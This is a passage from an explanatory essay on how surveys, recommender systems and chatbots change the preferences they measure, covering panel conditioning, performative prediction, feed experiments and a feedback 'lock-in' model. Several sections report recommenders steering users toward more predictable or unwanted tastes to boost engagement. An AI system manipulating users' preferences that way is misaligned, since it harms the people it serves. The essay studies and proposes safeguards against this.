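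The interview may also lead people to form opinions they didn't have before. Binswanger, Schunk and Toepoel (2013), in *Panel Conditioning in Difficult Attitudinal Questions*, found that new survey respondents said "don't know" significantly more often than experienced ones, but found no systematic difference in the opinions people gave. A researcher who looked only at those opinions would conclude that experience made no difference.

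Comparing the two groups' average answers can also mislead. Suppose 20% of the comparison group say they haven't thought about the charge, but only 8% of the interviewed group do. The average among people who gave a number then covers 80% of one group and 92% of the other, so the two sets of people are no longer alike, even though the city assigned them at random. The city should therefore treat the share without an opinion as a separate result and be cautious about comparing the averages of the rest.

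Finally, behaviour can change while answers stay the same. In the candy bar experiment by Morwitz and Fitzsimons, a question seems to have changed what students chose by bringing existing attitudes to mind. An interview about the charge could lead residents to sign a petition or buy a bus pass without changing the level of support they report. The city can check petition and bus pass records for both groups without asking them anything more. Cornesse and colleagues describe a study in which Bach and Eckman used official records this way and found that taking part in an employment survey made unemployed people more likely to join government job programmes. The effect grew with each further round of questions.

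### When people take part again and again

Repeated studies can have cumulative effects that a single interview doesn't, which survey researchers call panel conditioning. Cornesse and colleagues ran their experiment in the German Internet Panel, whose members normally answer a survey every two months. In 2020 the researchers invited 5,598 randomly chosen members to 16 additional weekly surveys about the pandemic and left 799 others on the usual schedule.

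The researchers then made 112 comparisons between the groups over the next year and a half. At first, 21 were statistically significant, compared with the five or six expected by chance. Five remained after a strict correction for the number of tests and adjustments for differences between the groups. Four of these were about the pandemic. People who had answered the extra surveys felt less personally threatened by the virus, by 0.81 points on an 11-point scale, and thought they were less likely to catch it. But they were more concerned about the pandemic in general and wanted the German states to have more power during a pandemic. They also felt less depressed.

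Cornesse and colleagues conclude that panel conditioning is a minor issue. The results are reassuring for questions unrelated to the extra surveys, but they don't show that the other 107 answers were unaffected. With at most 799 people in the comparison group and such a strict test, the study would usually have missed a shift of 0.1 standard deviations. The main analysis also left out invited members who never took part in the extra surveys, which weakens the random comparison. Everyone had already received at least ten survey invitations, so the experiment measured the effect of additional surveys rather than the effect of being surveyed at all.

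Another experiment shows how hard it can be to interpret a change after finding it. In *Measuring the Risks of Panel Conditioning in Survey Research*, Amaya, Hatley and Lau (2021) stopped asking 1,000 members of an American panel about news for 11 months, while inviting 10,855 others to six more surveys on the subject. Afterwards, 57% of those who had not been asked about news said they followed government and current affairs most of the time, compared with 50% of those invited to the extra surveys.

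Amaya and colleagues think the second group had probably become more honest, because people like to seem well informed until they trust the researchers. If so, the repeated questions improved the data. But the researchers acknowledge that people may also have become tired or careless. Random assignment shows that the extra surveys caused a difference, but without an independent record of how closely people followed the news, it can't show which group's answers were closer to the truth.

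The city can follow opinion over time without asking anyone the same question twice. Bertoli and colleagues propose giving people two different surveys in random order. Half the panel might answer a survey about the driving charge in week 1 and one about parks in week 5, and the other half would do the reverse. Subtracting the first half's answers about the charge from the second half's gives the change in opinion over the four weeks. The parks survey must not affect views on the charge, so a survey about buses would be a poor substitute.

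### Subtracting the effect from the results

To remove the interview's effect from its results, the city should report the comparison group's average of 5.7. Subtracting the estimated effect of −0.2 from the interviewed group's average of 5.5 gives the same figure, so there is no point in making that correction within the experiment.

A correction is more useful for people who have no comparison group. Suppose the city interviews 10,000 other residents, surveys them four weeks later and finds an average of 5.4, with a margin of error of ±0.05. Subtracting the estimated effect of −0.2 gives 5.6. But that estimate has a margin of ±0.245, so the corrected figure has a margin of about ±0.25. Interviewing 100,000 people would hardly reduce this margin, because almost all of the uncertainty comes from the correction.

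The correction also assumes that the interview affects the new residents as it affected the earlier ones. Suppose the interview lowers support by 0.6 points among car owners and raises it by 0.2 among everyone else. In a panel with equal numbers of each, the average effect is −0.2. If 75% of the new residents own cars, the average effect on them is −0.4, and the city's correction removes only half of it. A new version of the interviewer, different follow-up questions or a longer gap before the survey could also make the earlier estimate wrong.

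Sometimes the effect cancels out without correction. If the city interviews a new random sample every year and the interview always lowers support by 0.2, each year's figure is too low but the change from year to year is right. The same is true of a panel with a constant mix of new and experienced members, as long as the effect of experience stays the same.

In an ordinary panel, it can be impossible to separate the effect of the interviews from a real trend. Suppose average support is 6.0, then 5.9, then 5.8 among people who join in the first year, 5.9 and then 5.8 among those who join in the second, and 5.8 among those who join in the third. Support in the city may be falling by 0.1 a year while the interviews have no effect. Or the city's support may be steady, with each interview lowering participants' support by 0.1 and each year's recruits happening to start 0.1 lower than the last.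 Both explanations fit all the numbers. *Panel Conditioning in Fixed-Effects Models* (Okubo, 2026) proves that a panel alone can't reveal the level or the steady trend of the interviews' effect, however many people it includes. A panel can reveal whether the effect speeds up or slows down if people join every year and stay long enough.

The city can solve this by recruiting everyone at the beginning and randomly choosing the year each person starts. The groups should then have the same views apart from the effect of the interviews, which rules out the second explanation. As before, this works only if dropout doesn't make the groups different.

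The city can't correct individual answers, because the effect on any one person may differ from the average of −0.2. It also can't subtract the study's influence from the reasons people give, such as when a resident uses the word "unfair" after the interviewer suggested it.

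## Acting on the findings and publishing them

Even a careful study can change people's preferences if someone acts on its findings or publishes them. The city may measure support for the driving charge accurately, then use the result to redesign its journey planner and give the figure to newspapers. Residents will see different routes and read what their neighbours think, and both may affect what they want. This effect, in which using or publishing a prediction or finding changes what it describes, is called performativity.

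### When a prediction makes itself true

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gives an example of a forecast that affects the outcome it predicts. A bank thinks a loan applicant is likely to default, so it charges her a high interest rate to cover the risk. The high rate makes her more likely to default.

Standard machine learning assumes that data come from a fixed source. Perdomo and colleagues instead let the source depend on the model in use, and write it as D(θ), where θ stands for the model's settings. When a developer deploys new settings, people respond, and the next batch of data is different. Developers usually then retrain the model on the new data and deploy it again.

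Take a music service that estimates how many hours of jazz its listeners want each month. Without the service they would want 10. The more jazz the service thinks they want, the more it plays, and this adds half of its current estimate to their taste. So each new estimate is

10 + 0.5 × the current estimate

| Estimate in use | Hours listeners then want | Error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 10 | 15 | 5 |
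| 15 | 17.5 | 2.5 |
| 17.5 | 18.75 | 1.25 |
| 20 | 20 | 0 |

The estimates approach 20 and stop there, since 10 + 0.5 × 20 is 20. Perdomo and colleagues call such a point performatively stable. Retraining no longer changes the estimate, and the service predicts its listeners perfectly. But the estimate is 10 hours off from what they would want without the service, and no accuracy check on its own users can reveal this error.

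The size of the error depends on how strongly people respond. If each deployment changes the value being measured to 10 plus a share ε of the estimate, the estimates settle at 10/(1 − ε) when ε is below 1. That is about 10.5 when ε is 0.05 and 100 when ε is 0.9. When ε is 1, the estimates never settle and run 10, 20, 30 and so on. Perdomo and colleagues prove more generally that retraining converges if people's response is weak enough compared with how sharply the scoring rule penalises errors.

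Sometimes there is no stable point. If a journey planner predicts that a bridge will be busy, drivers may avoid it and leave it empty. If it then predicts an empty bridge, they all come back. Retraining would make the planner alternate between two wrong forecasts.

A stable model also isn't always the one with the smallest error. Perdomo and colleagues show this with a biased coin whose bias depends on the forecast. Suppose it lands heads 60% of the time if the forecast is 50%, and each point added to the forecast adds 0.2 points to the chance of heads. The stable forecast is 62.5%. A forecaster who wants the lowest average squared error should say 66.7%, although the coin will then land heads only 63.3% of the time. The higher forecast makes the coin more lopsided and so easier to predict, which reduces the error slightly more than the forecast's inaccuracy increases it. A system that learns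 to minimise its error after deployment can therefore push people further than one that simply retrains. But retraining isn't reliably safer. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) includes an example in which retraining settles on the model with the largest error of all.

The music service could have worked out listeners' original taste from its early records. When it estimated that they wanted 0 hours of jazz, they wanted 10, and when it estimated 10, they wanted 15. Each estimated hour therefore added half an hour to what they wanted, and their original taste was 10 hours. Once the estimate settles at 20, the service has no new variation to learn from. The calculation also assumes, as the theory does, that deploying the same model always produces the same behaviour. This may not be true of people, because they remember what they have heard. If a year of jazz has given listeners a lasting taste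 for it, switching the service off won't bring them back to 10 hours.

### Measuring the power to steer

Whether this loop matters in practice depends on how much a system can change its users. Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, define a firm's performative power as

P = sup over f of (1/N) × Σ E[dist(z(u), z_f(u))]

z(u) is a fact about user u, such as how long they watch a certain kind of video, and z_f(u) is what it would be if the firm took action f. The formula averages the distance between the two over all N users, then takes the largest average that any available action could produce ("sup" means roughly the maximum). Because it measures each person's distance before averaging, changes in opposite directions don't cancel out.

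Hardt and colleagues point out that a firm can predict well either by learning what people are like or by steering them towards more predictable behaviour. They prove that a firm with little performative power gains almost nothing by steering people rather than learning about them. In their simple market model, a monopoly that can personalise its decisions has the most power, while two firms that offer perfect substitutes can have none. A journey planner's influence is therefore a greater concern in a city with a single official planner than in one where residents choose between five.

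*An engine not a camera* (Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt, 2024) measured this power in online search. The study was prompted by a European antitrust case in which the Commission fined Google's parent company €2.42 billion for favouring its own shopping service in search results. Between September 2023 and January 2024, 85 volunteers used a browser extension that randomly rearranged some of their search results before they saw them. The researchers recorded 56,971 clicks, almost all on Google. They discarded each person's first four days, in case people behaved differently while they still had the study in mind.

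Moving Google's top result down one place cut its share of clicks from 43% to 24%. Moving it down two places cut its clicks by more than half. On searches where Google showed shopping boxes, moving the result down one place and having ads and boxes above it reduced its clicks by 66%.

Whichever result came first got the most clicks on average, in every order the researchers tried. If a search engine treated clicks as a measure of relevance, its users' clicks could therefore seem to confirm any of these orders. Google's order did contain real information, because the result it ranked first got more clicks in first place than the other results did there. The volunteers were people the researchers knew or had contacted, so the exact percentages may not hold for everyone. The experiment also measured where people clicked, which can change completely even when what they are looking for stays the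 same.

### Forecasting a recommender's influence

An experiment on users reveals a system's influence only after some of them have experienced it. Carroll and colleagues argue that designers should estimate the influence before deployment. They start with logs of what earlier recommenders showed people and what those people chose. A neural network estimates each person's current preferences from their history. The researchers then use an assumed rule to predict the person's next choice from those preferences, and train the network until its predictions match the log.

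Designers can test a new recommender on a simulated user before any real person uses it. The recommender chooses what to show, a network predicts what the user would choose, that choice is added to the user's history, and the process repeats. This produces a forecast of how preferences would develop under the new recommender. If the forecast moves too far from changes the designers consider safe, they can penalise the recommender for it during training.

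The researchers tested this on artificial users, whose true preferences they could look up. They made some tastes more predictable than others, so a recommender could raise engagement by moving users towards the more predictable ones. They then scored users' choices against the tastes the users had at the time, the tastes they started with, and the tastes they would have developed with random recommendations. The penalised system had to do well on all three measures.

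| Recommender | Current tastes | Initial tastes | Tastes under random recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-term, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-term, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long-term, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

Without a penalty, the long-term recommender got the most engagement by recommending things that people's original selves would, on balance, not have liked. The penalty fixed this but reduced engagement by about 30%. A company might find that hard to accept, though Carroll and colleagues call the reduction slight.

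These scores come from systems that trained on the artificial users directly. A system trained only on the network's simulation did nearly as well, with 5.48, 5.61 and 4.43. The network's forecasts were less reliable. For the unpenalised long-term recommender, it estimated a score of 2.05 in the last column, when the true score was −1.09. It still ranked the penalised system above the unpenalised one, but a designer who looked only at the estimate would have missed that the recommender was leading users to preferences they wouldn't otherwise have developed.

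The method also depends on the assumed rule for how people choose. In the simulation, the probability of choosing an item rises with how common it is among the recommendations and, exponentially, with how well it fits the person's taste. The designers need such a rule because a log contains choices and not preferences. Carroll and colleagues tried one wrong rule, and the estimates were still good. They suggest treating errors in predicting choices as a warning that the rule is wrong. But the search experiment shows that a rule that left out position could lead to large errors. A result that moved from second place to first would attract many more clicks, and the network's estimates might wrongly show a new taste. Real people's preferences also depend on their beliefs about the world, and the simulated users had no such beliefs.

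### How far feeds have moved real people

Field experiments suggest that changing a feed can change people's views, but usually not by much. In the X experiment described earlier, Gauthier and colleagues found that switching on the algorithm made people 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritise issues that Republicans consider important, and 5.5 points more likely to call the investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable. The researchers detected no effect on which party people identified with. According to the University of St.Gallen, where one of them works, party identity may take much longer to shift than an experiment of several weeks allows.

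An audit of X, described in *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026), suggests where such a shift could come from. The algorithmic feed showed left-leaning users over 22% more right-leaning content than the chronological feed did, and right-leaning users 17% less left-leaning content. This looks like a general rightward tilt rather than a feed matched to each side's preferences. But the audit measured only exposure, and X may have changed its algorithm since the 2023 experiment.

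Earlier experiments with Meta found no measurable change in political attitudes when researchers gave Facebook and Instagram users chronological feeds, removed reshared posts, showed fewer posts from like-minded sources or took away political ads. However, these users had already had algorithmic feeds for years, and on X, only switching the algorithm on had an effect. Finding no effect from switching a system off therefore doesn't show that the system never influenced anyone.

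The largest recent experiment was an attempt to reduce partisan hostility through social media feeds. In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) had 9,386 Americans install a browser extension that changed their feeds on Facebook, Reddit and X for up to six months around the 2024 election. Five versions of the extension promoted different content, such as posts likely to appeal to both parties or news from credible sources, while a control group kept its ordinary feeds. Together, the five versions reduced an index of hostility between the parties by 0.027 standard deviations. The gap between how warmly people felt towards their own party and towards the other narrowed by about 1.5 points on a 100-point scale.

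The researchers found no effect on well-being, knowledge of the news, empathy for the other side or support for political violence. They had registered ten outcomes in advance, and the effect on hostility is modest enough that it could be due to chance. But an earlier ten-day experiment on X by another team found a similar reduction of 2.1 points. The extension worked only on desktop computers, so participants still saw ordinary feeds on their phones. Stray and colleagues expect the effect would be larger if a platform changed everyone's feed, because users would influence each other and creators would adapt what they post.

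X's algorithm moved opinion by 0.12 standard deviations. If views on the driving charge have a standard deviation of 2.5 points, that would be a shift of 0.3 points on the city's scale, and a shift of 0.027 standard deviations would be about 0.07 points. These figures can't be converted directly into the "half" in the jazz example, which describes how much taste responds to the system's estimate. But given these figures, a response that large seems unlikely for political opinions, at least over a few months.

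Tastes in entertainment may be easier to change than political views, but the evidence about them is harder to interpret. The celebrity sleep reminders that Luo and colleagues studied also raised total use of the video platform by 2.18% during the campaign. The researchers think the system had discovered a taste that people already had. If so, it influenced behaviour by serving people's preferences better, but a measure of performative power would still count that influence.

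Researchers can follow the loop for longer in simulations. Earlier work by Barlacchi and colleagues suggested that recommenders make each shopper's purchases more varied. In *The Diversity Paradox Revisited*, Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2026) ran a new simulation based on Amazon purchases and music listening. Individual choices were more varied in simulations where people followed recommendations more often, but when the researchers followed the same simulated people over time, variety fell with every recommender they tested. A company that compares heavy and light users at a single moment could likewise wrongly conclude that its system broadens people's tastes.

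### Language models that learn from their users

A chatbot can express an opinion and argue for it, while a recommender system can only select from existing content. Developers train chatbots partly on people's preferences, and those chatbots then talk to the same population, whose later preferences become new training data. In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) argue that this loop could entrench existing beliefs and reduce the variety of views until a false belief is very hard to dislodge.

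The problem in their mathematical model is double counting. A resident tells a chatbot that the charge will ruin local shops. The chatbot learns from her and from others like her, and later tells her that shops will suffer. She takes this as independent confirmation, although it partly reflects her own opinion. She becomes more confident, and the chatbot learns from that too.

In the model, N − 1 people and one AI are trying to estimate the same unknown quantity, and everyone keeps collecting their own evidence. The AI gives each person's belief a weight of λ₁, and each person gives the AI's belief a weight of λ₂, where 1 means trusting it as much as their own. If

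(N − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂ > 1

the group becomes confident in a wrong answer and never recovers, however much evidence comes in. Below the threshold, people eventually reach the truth. With 100 people, it takes only weights slightly above 0.1.

In the jazz example, a weak influence produced a small error however many listeners there were, because the service learned their average. Here weak influences add up, because the AI treats each person as a separate source of evidence. With both weights at 0.05, a hundred people give 100 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25, which is below the threshold, but a thousand give 2.5, which is above it. A chatbot with millions of users has not necessarily passed the threshold. Qiu and colleagues point out that trust tends to shrink as a group grows, and that fact-checking and information from outside the group counteract this effect. The model is also about facts, whereas there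 may be no correct answer to how much someone should like a driving charge. For preferences, the concern is that people's views will converge or move away from what they would have been.

Qiu and colleagues also simulated the loop with 100 agents, all played by a small GPT-4.1 model. The agents repeatedly consulted an "authority" that had learned its views from them. On all four topics, their opinions varied at first but ended up clustered near one extreme. The agents had instructions to trust the authority and received no new evidence, so the simulation shows that the loop can occur in a conversation between models, but it is weak evidence of how people would behave.

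The researchers looked for evidence from people in about a year of WildChat chatbot conversations, measuring how varied the moral, political and religious ideas in users' messages were. Variety fell over time among GPT-4 users but rose among GPT-3.5 users. The trend in variety turned downwards at each of the three dates when the site switched to an updated model. When the researchers followed heavy users individually, all six measures pointed to a loss of variety after updates, but only two of the results were statistically significant, and the result for the main measure was not.

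The researchers call this early evidence and say they don't know why the drops occurred. Something else may have changed at the same time, such as who was using the site or what they used it for. The study also has no comparison group of people who kept talking to the old model. A developer could create one by updating the model for randomly chosen users first.

One proposed solution is to give everyone a different AI model. *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use* (2026) describes a theoretical model of writing in which a shared assistant can make people's language much more alike, while personalisation can preserve the differences. Qiu and colleagues anticipate such proposals and argue that personalisation only replaces one large echo chamber with many small ones. Both could be right, because the first claim is about differences between people and the second is about whether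 each person can still change their mind.

*Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* favours personalisation but accepts both dangers and proposes limits on personalisation. It cites research in which prolonged use of a language model led to nearly 70% more essays that stayed neutral on a contested question. Those essays also became less varied, but they moved towards the middle, whereas the simulated agents ended up at the extremes. So there is some reason to expect shared models to make people's views more alike, but much less reason to be confident about which views people would end up with.

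### Publishing the result

A published figure can influence people who never took part in the study. If newspapers report that 58% of residents support the charge, some may join the majority because they like to be on the winning side or assume that so many people must have a good reason. Researchers call this a bandwagon effect. Others may side with the minority, or not vote because the outcome looks settled.

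In 1954 the economist Herbert Simon showed that a published forecast can be accurate despite these reactions. If small changes in the forecast cause only small changes in the vote, some figure will still be correct after voters have reacted to it. Suppose 48% would vote for the charge if they expected an even split, and each point that the published figure falls below 50% lowers that share by 0.2 points. Publishing 48% would lead to a vote of 47.6%, but publishing 47.5% would lead to a vote of 47.5%. Like the music service at 20 hours, the forecaster would be right partly because of the forecast.

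The effects of published polls are hard to isolate because the events that move a poll also move voters. Rebecca Morton and colleagues studied French overseas territories that used to vote after the media had reported exit polls from the mainland, until a reform changed the timing. They estimated that knowing the likely result had reduced turnout by about 11 percentage points, and that those who did vote were more likely to choose the expected winner. These exit polls came out when the election was practically over, so an ordinary poll weeks beforehand should have less effect on turnout.

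Policy questions are closer to the city's problem. In a survey experiment, David Rothschild and Neil Malhotra gave participants different figures for a policy's popularity, and found that people supported the policy more when they thought others did. Such experiments measure opinions right after people read a figure, with no opponents to dispute it. They show that a poll can change people's opinions, but not that the change would last until a vote.

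### Keeping the influence small and visible

The city should finish all its interviews before it publishes anything, or the first results will affect the later answers. It could announce the release date before anyone has seen the results, so that nobody can time the release to help one side. This would be fairer than waiting until after a referendum, because officials would then know during the campaign what residents think, while residents wouldn't.

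The city should publish a range, such as the 49% to 64% from the earlier example of two question wordings. A headline average of 56.5% would lead residents to believe there was a clear majority, which the study hadn't established. A range may still influence people, but it won't prompt them to side with a majority that might not exist.

The city can measure the effect of publication beforehand. It could tell the result to a random half of a new sample, ask everyone in the sample how strongly they support the charge, and compare the two halves. This won't work once the figure is in the news, because the other half will have seen it too. The experiment reveals the result to some residents early, so it should be small and take place just before the release.

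The journey planner also needs a lasting holdout group. The city could show these users a plain list of routes sorted by arrival time and keep their data out of the main planner's training. In the jazz example, such a group would still want 10 hours when everyone else wanted 20. The city should ask both groups the same questions before the planner changes, a few weeks later, and again after a year, because an influence that builds up through retraining may be too small to detect at first.

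Retraining less often also helps. If the music service had stopped at its first estimate of 10 hours, its listeners would have settled at 15 hours instead of 20. But the estimate would then look five hours too low, and anyone who judged the service by its accuracy would want to retrain it. Its engineers need to see the holdout group's figure beside the service's estimate to tell how much of the error is a mistake about people's tastes and how much is the effect of the service.
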